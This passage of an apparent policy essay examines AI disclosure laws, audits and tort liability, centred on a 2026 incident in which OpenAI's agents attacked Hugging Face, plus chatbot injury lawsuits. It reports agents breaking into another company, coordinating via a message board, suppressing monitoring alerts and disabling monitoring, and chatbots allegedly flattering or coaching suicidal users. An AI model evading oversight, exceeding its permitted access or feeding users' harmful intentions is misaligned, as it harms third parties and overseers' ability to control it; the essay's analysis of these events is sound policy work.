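- **27 June.** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, as the company disclosed two months later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.
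- **11–16 July.** The agents attacked Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were.
- **By 21 July.** OpenAI learned that it was responsible and said so publicly. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on a presentation by the company. After an internal investigation it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, and found that Hugging Face had already done so.
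- **August.** State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, and on 5 August the company described the agents' message board at a security conference. It apparently also learned of the Australian access that month. On 26 August it published a technical report, and the outside investigators published theirs.
- **September and October.** OpenAI apparently told the Australian government about the Medicare portal in September. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena (accounts differ on which of the two months it arrived). In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).
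- **16 November.** California sued. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI had recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The October discovery may be a better candidate for a mandatory report than the July attack. Those agents were working inside the company, so the exception for evaluations looks harder to invoke, and interfering with alerts clearly subverts monitoring. To require a report, the incident would still have to involve deception and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Reports are confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

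The figure of 80 is the most important item if it is accurate. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that it exceeds both what OpenAI had disclosed publicly and what outside researchers had found. However, it is the company's own count of events, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, and we can't tell how many were serious without knowing what OpenAI means by losing control. The state says OpenAI refused its request for details, which the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes as stonewalling. No court has tested any of these claims.

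OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has the same problem and that the lawsuit singles it out. It also pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, and the affected organizations it had notified. This is a fair answer to the charge that it hid the Hugging Face attack, since it published far more about that attack than the state said it had to. Its answer is weaker on the other incidents, because the state apparently learned the total only after it had opened an investigation and could demand answers. That power comes with enforcement, not with SB 53's reporting rules.

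The report that revealed the 27 June alert came out 60 days later. Hugging Face could have used that warning in the first two weeks, but by late August it was useful mainly to investigators, lawyers and other companies' security teams.

### What older disclosure laws have achieved

Governments have required companies to publish information about food, water, loans and many other things, so there is a lot of research on when this works. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, studied a range of such laws and found that disclosure works only when people can easily use the information in a decision they already make, and when companies notice the changed decisions and improve in response.

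A published risk assessment for a frontier model gives customers little reason to change what they buy. A business choosing a coding assistant cares about price and quality, and it has little reason to pay more because a rival's model is slightly less likely to help a terrorist. The people who would suffer most from a catastrophe may not be customers. The readers who can use the assessment are more likely to be regulators, insurers, journalists and researchers, and disclosure will change companies' behaviour only as far as those readers can impose consequences.

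Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that people mostly don't read disclosures, often can't understand them, and seldom decide better when they do. They say legislators keep requiring disclosure because it costs the government little and offends hardly anyone. Most of their examples are documents for ordinary consumers, such as loan terms and medical consent forms, so their objection has less force against a system card that a few hundred specialists read closely, as the Midas Project evidently did. But their account of why legislators like disclosure fits the history of SB 53 rather well.

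Disclosure has measurably improved compliance with drinking water standards. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to send customers an annual report listing any violations of federal standards. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) examined 517 water systems in Massachusetts and estimated that the larger ones, which had to mail the report directly to customers, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. But suppliers already had to meet legal limits and test their water, so customers could learn from the report how often their supplier had failed the same tests that others had to pass. SB 53 has no equivalent limits or tests.

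Restaurant hygiene grades are simple, based on real inspections and posted in the window, but even they may not have made diners measurably safer. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display a letter grade from their inspections in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) estimated that this cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, and the grades became a favourite example of disclosure that works. Using better data, Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) found the same apparent benefit in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the county introduced the grades, so illness was going to fall anyway.

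The water result is encouraging for laws that require performance to be reported against a common standard, but much less so for laws under which each company writes its own standard and assesses its own performance against it.

### Independent audits

An independent audit is an obvious remedy for unverified disclosure, provided the auditor can see the developer's internal evidence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues recommend aviation software as a model in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). Its makers must document their work throughout the software's life under a common standard so that aviation authorities can audit it, and they face legal consequences if they don't comply. Frontier AI has no settled standard of that kind, which makes an auditor's job harder.

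OpenAI set limits on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They looked at events from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how effective its safeguards were, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

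Within those limits, their work was very useful. Much of what the public knows about how the agents cooperated comes from their report, and they stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked. But the report explains the agents' conduct much better than OpenAI's, which a regulator or court would most want to know about. METR itself has called for broader investigations that trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and assess whether the planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

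SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, and SB 53 dropped them. States have since begun to bring them back. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on the subject:

- **AB 1405** creates a state register of AI auditors and requires them to be objective and independent of the companies they assess.
- **SB 813** has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations", bodies with the expertise and methods to evaluate risks from AI. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing them.

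Both mainly regulate who qualifies as an auditor rather than whether developers must hire one. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, that includes independent auditing in its regulation of developers. OpenAI backed SB 315, which The Next Web describes as stronger than SB 53.

Who picks and pays the auditor may matter as much as whether there is one. An auditor who depends on the developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. State approval can keep out incompetent auditors, but developers who choose freely from the approved list can still look for the most lenient auditor on it.

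Good evidence on the accuracy of disclosure comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that when plants chose and paid their own auditors, as was usual, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the plants then polluted less. A similar arrangement for AI would be fairly cheap compared with training a frontier model, although far fewer people are qualified to audit AI than to measure pollution.

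Even an honest audit is easy to pass if the auditor checks a developer against the developer's own framework and that framework is vague. An auditor can confirm that the developer ran its tests and reported the results correctly, but a test that finds no dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks one. The model may also change a month after the audit.

Formal compliance can also hide serious problems. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that people inside the system overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while official procedures carried on as usual. An auditor who visited OpenAI in early June might have confirmed that it had an isolated test environment and a tool to monitor it. But the environment had a flaw that nobody knew about, and when the tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack,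 OpenAI didn't act on it in time.

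## How the threat of paying damages deters harm, and when it does not

An alert like the one OpenAI failed to act on in time is useful only if someone is free to investigate it, and employing that person costs money. The economic case for lawsuits is that a company that must pay for the accidents it causes has a reason to spend the right amount on preventing them.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

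Suppose a developer's agents have a 5% chance each year of breaking into another company and doing $100 million of damage (the examples in this section use invented numbers). A team that watches the alerts around the clock would cost $2 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. It would prevent an expected $4 million of damage a year, so it is worth having. A second team would cost another $2 million a year and cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent only $500,000 of expected damage a year, so the developer would do better to spend the money on something else.

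The general rule is that a precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. American lawyers associate the rule with Judge Learned Hand, who put it into algebra in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. In economists' notation, x is the amount a company spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm. The best x minimises the total, x + p(x)h. In the example, that total is $5 million a year with no team, $3 million with one, and $4.5 million with two.

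A company that doesn't have to pay for the damage saves nothing by spending the $2 million, because the harm falls on somebody else. If it must pay in full, its own costs are also x + p(x)h, so it hires the first team but not the second. No official has to know what either team would have achieved. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) shows that this works in theory under both of the main rules that courts use. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes harm, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care, so a developer would rather spend $2 million on the first team than face $5 million in expected damages for not hiring it.

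Negligence is harder for a court to apply, because the court has to decide how much care was reasonable and find out how much the company took. It also leaves some of the harm with the victims. After the developer hires its team, there is still a 1% chance of a break-in, and the developer doesn't have to pay for the expected harm of $1 million a year. It will therefore run the agents as long as they earn it more than $2 million, although their full cost is $3 million. Shavell gives research and development as an example of an activity that is hard to fit into a standard of care. This is a serious limitation for frontier AI, where the decision to build a more capable model at all may matter more than the care a company takes while building it.

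Liability can also deter too much. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) points out that courts make mistakes, and that companies that can't predict how a court will rule may avoid useful activities altogether. A developer is especially likely to do too little if it must pay for all the harm its model does but can't charge for much of the good. For example, a model that helped cure a disease would benefit many people who never paid the developer.

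### Shavell's comparison with regulation

Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which appeared in a law journal in 1984. He argued that the choice between them depends on four things:

- whether the companies or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do
- how likely a company is to escape being sued
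- what each system costs to run

He thought existing law broadly followed this logic, since courts deal with most ordinary accidents while agencies regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he concluded that neither liability nor regulation is fully effective alone, because regulators lack knowledge and some companies escape suit or can't pay damages.

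**Knowledge** points towards liability for frontier developers. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), who applied this theory to them in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect a large gap in information and technical skill between the companies and any regulator. ("Tort" is the lawyers' word for a wrong that lets the victim sue for damages.)

A company can respond sensibly to the threat of damages only if it has a fair idea of the risk, and OpenAI needed about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Government scientists may well know more than the company does about biological weapons, and they can't publish much of what they know. Jurors who have to decide whether a developer was careful depend on expert witnesses, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that many of the leading researchers have close ties to the companies. So developers' superior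 knowledge is a good reason to avoid detailed rules that an agency can't evaluate, but a weaker reason to leave unfamiliar dangers to the courts.

**Administrative cost** also slightly favours liability, because lawyers and judges are needed only after something goes wrong, while inspectors must be paid every year. But Shavell cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives, the parties and the courts spend a dollar or more. An AI regulator would also have only a handful of frontier developers to watch, whereas a city health department has thousands of restaurants. For the largest harms, either system would cost very little compared with what is at stake.

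The chance of **escaping suit**, however, weakens deterrence for many AI harms, because a developer has no reason to fear paying for damage that nobody traces to it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a thief uses a model to steal a bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. When agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, about four months passed before Reuters connected them to OpenAI. Tran (2026) describes another difficulty in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, using the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may be able to sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer would also be responsible.

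Some victims know who hurt them but won't sue, because a lawsuit costs more than they lost. Shavell gives an extreme case in which a company could prevent a certain harm by spending a hundredth of what the harm would cost. If each victim's loss is smaller than the cost of suing, nobody sues, and the company has no reason to spend even that. This is a problem for diffuse harms such as fake recordings, but much less so when a chatbot badly injures a single user.

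### A developer that can't pay

**Ability to pay** is the consideration that most clearly favours regulation for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more in damages than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions of dollars, but the utility can't lose more than $100 million, so it may build a plant that is too dangerous to be worth having and then spend too little on making it safe.

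Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion accident. The developer could halve that chance for $200 million a year. This would prevent an expected $500 million of harm a year (0.05% of $1 trillion), far more than it costs. But the developer would save an expected $25 million a year (0.05% of $50 billion), because it can't lose more than the $50 billion it has. If it cares only about money, it won't spend $200 million to save $25 million. If it also has an even chance of escaping liability, its expected saving falls to $12.5 million.

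Liability works much better for an accident that the same developer can pay for. Suppose the harm is $10 billion, the chance is again 0.1% a year, and the developer can halve it for $1 million:

| | $1 trillion accident | $10 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the precaution | $200 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm it prevents | $500 million | $5 million |
| Developer's saving if it is always held liable | $25 million | $5 million |
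| Developer's saving with a 50% chance of escape | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Does the developer take the precaution? | No | Yes |

The threat of damages is enough to prevent the smaller accident, which would do $10 billion of damage, because the developer can pay and the precaution is cheap. If the precaution cost $4 million, it would still be worth taking, but a developer with an even chance of escaping liability would refuse to pay for it. A court could correct this by doubling the damages in the cases that succeed. But doubling a $1 trillion award would not further deter a company with $50 billion, because it could not pay even the original award.

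The figures in the table assume strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, so it avoids the whole 0.1% chance of losing $50 billion. That is worth $50 million a year, twice as much as under strict liability but still only a quarter of what the precaution costs. By similar reasoning, Shavell concluded that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants V. Judgment Proof Injurers*, dispute this conclusion for most cases. They also argue that being unable to pay and avoiding a lawsuit have different effects on how much care a company takes.

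Judgment-proof companies can even take too much care. Victims can't collect money that a company has already spent on precautions, so if an accident would bankrupt the company anyway, the victims in effect fund part of those precautions. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can lead to too much care when precautions make an accident less likely, but not when they only make it smaller. The effect is tiny in the trillion-dollar example. The developer spends $200 million on precautions, and there is a 0.05% chance that this money would otherwise have gone to victims, so the discount is worth $100,000 a year.

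The developer might not even have to pay the full $50 billion. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges sometimes find ways to limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider enormous or indeterminate liability unfair.

### What else might make a developer careful

These calculations assume that a developer cares only about money and fears only a court judgment. Real developers have other reasons to avoid disasters, and some are much richer than the one in the example.

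If the developer were worth more than $400 billion, halving the chance of losing everything would save it more than $200 million a year, and it would take the precaution. Under a negligence rule, a worth of $200 billion would be enough. Google's parent, Alphabet, is worth well over $1 trillion, so the example doesn't show that Google would skip this precaution. The growth in developers' wealth is a good reply for accidents that cost up to about that much. But a company can put a risky business in a subsidiary, and unless a court makes the parent pay too, only the subsidiary's assets are at stake. Newer developers may also have far less to lose than Alphabet. And some disasters that people in the field worry about, such as a severe engineered pandemic, could cost many times what any company is worth.

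A company can suffer a damaged reputation and a lower share price even if no court finds it liable. If customers leave after a break-in, the developer loses money even if the victim never sues. These losses add most to deterrence when the public knows who was responsible but the legal case is weak. They add less when nobody can identify the model, or when the people hurt are not customers and the customers don't much care.

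Damage to the developer's reputation would add little deterrence for the $1 trillion accident, because a successful lawsuit would already take all $50 billion from the shareholders. At most, the loss of customers could offset the chance of escaping liability and bring the developer's saving from $12.5 million back to $25 million, still far below $200 million.

Insurers could charge careless developers more, which would give them a reason to take care every year rather than only after a disaster. This may already be starting for modest losses, since Tran reports that major insurers are trying out policies for financial losses from chatbot errors. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough cover. At a fair price, insurance against the $1 trillion accident would cost the developer $1 billion a year, and $950 million of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on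 the victims. Shavell also shows that insurance can make matters worse if the insurer can't see how careful the company is, because the company then pays the same premium whether or not it takes care. Nobody has much experience yet judging how careful a frontier developer is, and van der Merwe and colleagues say that insurers may find it impossible to cover unprecedented catastrophes.

Perhaps a better reply is that the same precaution often prevents both small accidents and large ones. A developer that isolates its test environment properly to avoid a $10 billion lawsuit also makes it less likely that a model will escape and do $1 trillion of damage. Liability for accidents a company can pay for can therefore reduce the risk of accidents it can't. This argument works well for containment and monitoring, where minor failures are fairly common and give companies practice. It is weaker for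 precautions that matter only in a catastrophe. Filtering out help with making a pathogen, for instance, may prevent few small accidents, so a developer gets little financial benefit from it until it is needed.

Finally, managers may be afraid of a disaster. It could harm them and their families, and most people don't want to be responsible for thousands of deaths. Unlike the threat of damages, this fear isn't limited by what the developer can pay, so it could deter a catastrophe that damages can't. The threat of damages may also worry managers less than it worries shareholders. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can come years or even decades after a claim. By then, the people who made the decision may have left.

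But how much the threat of damages deters managers depends on what they believe. A manager who thinks the chance of disaster is one in a million will have little fear of damages, even if the true chance is one in a thousand. A manager who expects a rival to build the same model anyway may see no point in holding back. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a related problem similar to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and pay too much. The developers most eager to build and release powerful models will tend to be those that judge their own models safest, whether or not they are right. The threat of lawsuits will do little to restrain a company that sincerely underestimates the danger, because it expects to pay nothing.

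## Private lawsuits for injury

Chatbot companies already face a real threat of damages. Families began suing them in 2024, and by late 2026 dozens of these cases were before the courts. By then a jury had also ruled against two social media companies on a closely related theory, but apparently no jury has decided a chatbot case yet.

### The cases so far

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In October 2024, she sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the app. Hers was the first lawsuit over a bodily injury from talking to an AI chatbot, according to *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* from Moody's. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims go ahead. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group on Garcia's side, noted that Google and the app's two founders also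 had to stay in the case. The parties settled by January 2026, without testing the claims at trial.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They say ChatGPT isolated him from his family and coached him towards suicide, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. Seven more suits followed in November. In one, the plaintiffs blame GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT ran on at the time, for the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

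In February 2026 a California court assigned 12 of these cases to one San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman, who handles the questions they share while each family keeps its own claim. Five of the first eight were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By July there were about two dozen cases. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years. Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, but no trial date has emerged.

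Other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT helped or encouraged someone else to hurt them. The table lists the main cases of both kinds and the social media verdict.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (October 2024) | A chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Most claims survived in May 2025; settled by January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (August 2025) | ChatGPT coached a 16-year-old towards suicide | One of the coordinated San Francisco cases |
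| Greenwich, Connecticut (two suits, late 2025) | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | In April 2026 a federal judge let the son's estate sue alongside the mother's |
| Stalking case (April 2026) | A man used ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend | A court ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked |
| Florida State University (several suits) | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a shooting that killed two people | In November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims |
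| Tumbler Ridge, Canada (30 new suits in September 2026) | ChatGPT induced a shooter who killed eight people | In November 2026 OpenAI disputed that it had a duty to warn |
| *Gates v. OpenAI* (October 2026) | ChatGPT helped a woman plan to poison her husband | Recently filed |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | Features of Instagram and YouTube harmed a child | $6 million verdict in March 2026; new trial refused in June |

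### Proving negligence

To win a negligence claim, the Raines have to prove that OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused his death, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

Duty is usually easy to establish when a company's own product hurts its user. OpenAI's defence therefore concentrates on what Adam did. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it blames his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms of service required minors to have a parent's permission and banned everyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm. This defence is probably weaker than it looks. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a contract can sometimes limit a company's duty of care but doesn't create it. The company owes that duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Minors can usually cancel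 contracts, and a woman whose son kills her never agreed to OpenAI's terms. A company that knows teenagers ignore its age rule will also struggle to persuade a jury that their use was unforeseeable.

A duty is much harder to establish when a ChatGPT user attacks somebody else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's position that it couldn't have known what the Florida State gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports its argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases that courts shouldn't hold it to the standard for psychotherapists, who must sometimes act on a patient's credible threats. California's Supreme Court created that duty in 1976, after a man told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and then killed her.

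OpenAI has a reasonable point. A therapist knows each patient fairly well, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write crime fiction or say things in anger. If OpenAI had to report every apparent threat, it would send the police to the homes of many harmless people. But the plaintiffs may not need to win that argument. They can argue instead that OpenAI should have built a chatbot that stops helping someone who is plainly planning a murder, which would not require reporting anyone.

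Next, the plaintiff has to show carelessness. Courts look at industry standards, expert evidence and any statute that protects people from this type of harm. In four of the first eight ChatGPT cases, the plaintiffs rely on a California law against deliberately helping someone commit suicide. That law is hard to apply here because the crime requires a deliberate act and no OpenAI employee took part in the conversations. SB 53 doesn't help these families much either, since the frameworks it requires are about catastrophes.

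In the Raine case, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A juror might take this as proof that the safeguards worked, or might conclude that OpenAI's software detected a boy in danger each time and kept the conversation going.

Causation is probably the hardest step in the suicide cases. OpenAI points out that Adam told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The plaintiffs have better evidence than in most product cases, because they have a word-for-word record of what the product did, but that record can't show what Adam would have done without the chatbot. Social media companies make a similar argument. In September 2026, they and a group of teenage plaintiffs disputed whether jurors in the next trials should hear about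 alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

California juries can also divide the blame. If a jury in a hypothetical case put the damages at $5 million and found the user 30% at fault, the developer would still pay $3.5 million. Misuse by the user therefore tends to reduce an award rather than defeat the claim, unless the jury decides that the misuse was the sole cause of the injury.

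Finally, the loss must be a kind that the law compensates. Death, injury and damaged property qualify, but purely financial or emotional losses often don't. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed claims that DraftKings, a gambling company, had designed its app to be addictive, because products liability in that state requires a physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* presents the ruling as a limit on design claims in general. California's Supreme Court was similarly strict about negligence in 2019, when it refused to compensate businesses that lost customers after a gas leak drove residents away. By the same reasoning, a shop that lost a week's trade because an AI agent crashed its bank's computers might have no claim.

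### Suing over a defective product

Plaintiffs can also claim that the chatbot was a defective product. In some states, they then don't have to prove that the company was careless. Unlike a negligence claim, this one depends on whether software is a product at all.

In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was inside a physical object. But in *Garcia*, Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims were about design choices such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in the chatbot's messages. Lawyers disagree about how much she decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court found that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq says the question remained open. She ruled only on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations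 are true, and the case settled before the question was finally decided.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in the San Francisco cases, and in October 2026 it told the Florida court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. National Law Review says this argument would be "dispositive" if a court accepted it. That seems too strong, because a negligence claim doesn't depend on whether a product caused the injury. In the social media litigation, for example, the Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, dismissed the products-liability claims against the platforms in October 2023 but kept the negligence claim, as she recalled in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they had designed their features, so the plaintiff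 won without having to prove that Instagram is a product.

If a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the plaintiff has to show a defect. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This shift in the burden of proof matters a lot for AI because the company holds most of the evidence.

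The families' main complaint about design is that ChatGPT was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users even when they were delusional or suicidal. It is unclear how a court should judge the "design" of a model whose behaviour comes out of training on huge amounts of text, since nobody at OpenAI directly designed its tendency to agree with Zane Shamblin. But engineers do directly choose the features around a model, including age checks, memory of earlier conversations, and whether a chat ends when the user is in crisis. Plaintiffs will probably do better if they challenge those features. If so, products liability will give companies more reason to improve the app than to limit what the model can do, even though the model's abilities are the larger part of the danger for pathogens or cyberattacks.

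A product can also be defective because the company failed to warn people about it. Mondaq's other article on these cases, *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, predicts that failure to warn will become more important for AI than it was for social media, because companies knew or should have known that chatbots would make some users dependent or reinforce their delusions. These claims depend on which risk the company knew about. That was one reason a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let the two Greenwich suits proceed side by side in April 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he thought OpenAI might have known different things about the danger to users and the danger to the people around them.

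A warning helps a parent decide whether to let a child use an app, but it does not stop a user who wants to hurt people, because he already knows that what he is asking for is dangerous.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an internet company as the publisher of material someone else provided. It has protected social media companies from many lawsuits, but it fits chatbots badly because the company's own model writes the words. According to Mondaq, Sam Altman seemed to distance generative AI from this protection at a Senate hearing in May 2023, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same year that it might not cover AI output. A developer could reply that a model only recombines other people's text, but that is hard to argue about a new conversation with a particular user. So far, Section 230 hasn't been central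 to the chatbot cases.

Free speech is a more serious defence. Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive its chatbots' output. Judge Conway let the company assert its users' rights, but wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. In the Florida State cases, OpenAI argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information. One victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

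Plaintiffs avoid both defences by suing over design rather than content, and the Los Angeles verdict shows that this can work with a jury. On 9 June 2026, the judge refused Meta and YouTube's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". She also held that *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's main decision on platforms' free speech, concerned how companies select and moderate posts and didn't settle whether they can be liable for harmful features.

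The verdict may be overturned. Meta said it expects to win on appeal, and no appeals court appears to have ruled yet. Some scholars would welcome a reversal. Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, wrote that he "vigorously" disagreed with the rulings that let the social media cases proceed despite Section 230.

Even if the verdict stands, it will help AI plaintiffs less than they hope. A court can fairly easily separate an endless feed from its content, because the feed can keep a teenager awake whatever the posts are about. With a chatbot, the harmful "feature" is often the content itself. A family that complains of sycophancy, for example, is complaining about what the chatbot wrote. Mondaq expects the Section 230 and free speech defences to be weaker in AI cases than they were for social media. That is convincing for Section 230,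 but the free speech defence may be stronger in AI cases, except when the plaintiff sues over something like a missing age check.

### Three hypothetical cases, two years later

In their 2024 article, van der Merwe and colleagues described three ways a frontier developer might injure a stranger, and thought existing law could plausibly make the developer liable in each. Two of the three have since come fairly close to happening.

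*Careless development.* Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as part of a test. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. OpenAI's agents did something very similar to Hugging Face in July 2026, though they caused much less damage. Of the three cases, this one presents the fewest legal obstacles. No user misused the model, the victim had not agreed to terms that covered the attack, Section 230 is irrelevant, and breaking into a computer isn't speech. A plaintiff could show the jury the monitoring alert that OpenAI received two weeks before the incident. Hugging Face might also argue that this kind of testing is "abnormally dangerous", like storing explosives in a city, which would make OpenAI strictly liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that courts rarely add to the list of such activities.

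There may not be much to claim, so a private suit would put little financial pressure on OpenAI. It isn't clear how a court would value the copied code and the clean-up, or whether all of it counts as property damage. The lawsuits reported so far over the attack have come from states.

A user might give a released model a harmless goal, such as making money, and the model might on its own hack into bank accounts to reach it. A court would have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen this, and how to divide the blame among the developer, the user and any company in between. After July 2026, a developer can hardly claim that such behaviour was unimaginable. But the publicly known attacks by OpenAI's agents happened in research and testing, and no private plaintiff appears to have won, or even brought to trial, a case about a released agent that misbehaved.

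*Intentional misuse.* A company might release a model without proper safeguards, and a criminal might use it to write a worm that he couldn't have written otherwise. Courts now face the same legal question in the shooting cases, the stalking case and *Gates*. They usually ask whether the crime was foreseeable. If it was, the criminal's choice doesn't automatically excuse the company that helped him. Frontier developers would find it awkward to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, because they have spent years telling the public that it might happen. Some courts may protect them anyway. Judges in some states have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable crimes, partly because they thought such suits would be bad for society or too hard for courts to manage. Other states have taken a different approach.

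The real cases are also weaker than the hypothetical one on causation, because Van der Merwe and colleagues assumed that the criminal needed the model. A man with a gun doesn't need ChatGPT to shoot people on a campus, and if it only gave him facts that he could have looked up, the plaintiffs will struggle to show that it made a difference. Prosecutors charged James Gates's wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times, so he may first have to prove that there was a plot. The causal link could be much stronger in a case about a pathogen or a sophisticated computer worm, because few people have the skill to make one alone. A bad precedent from the shooting cases could make it harder to sue over these kinds of misuse, which people in the field worry about most.

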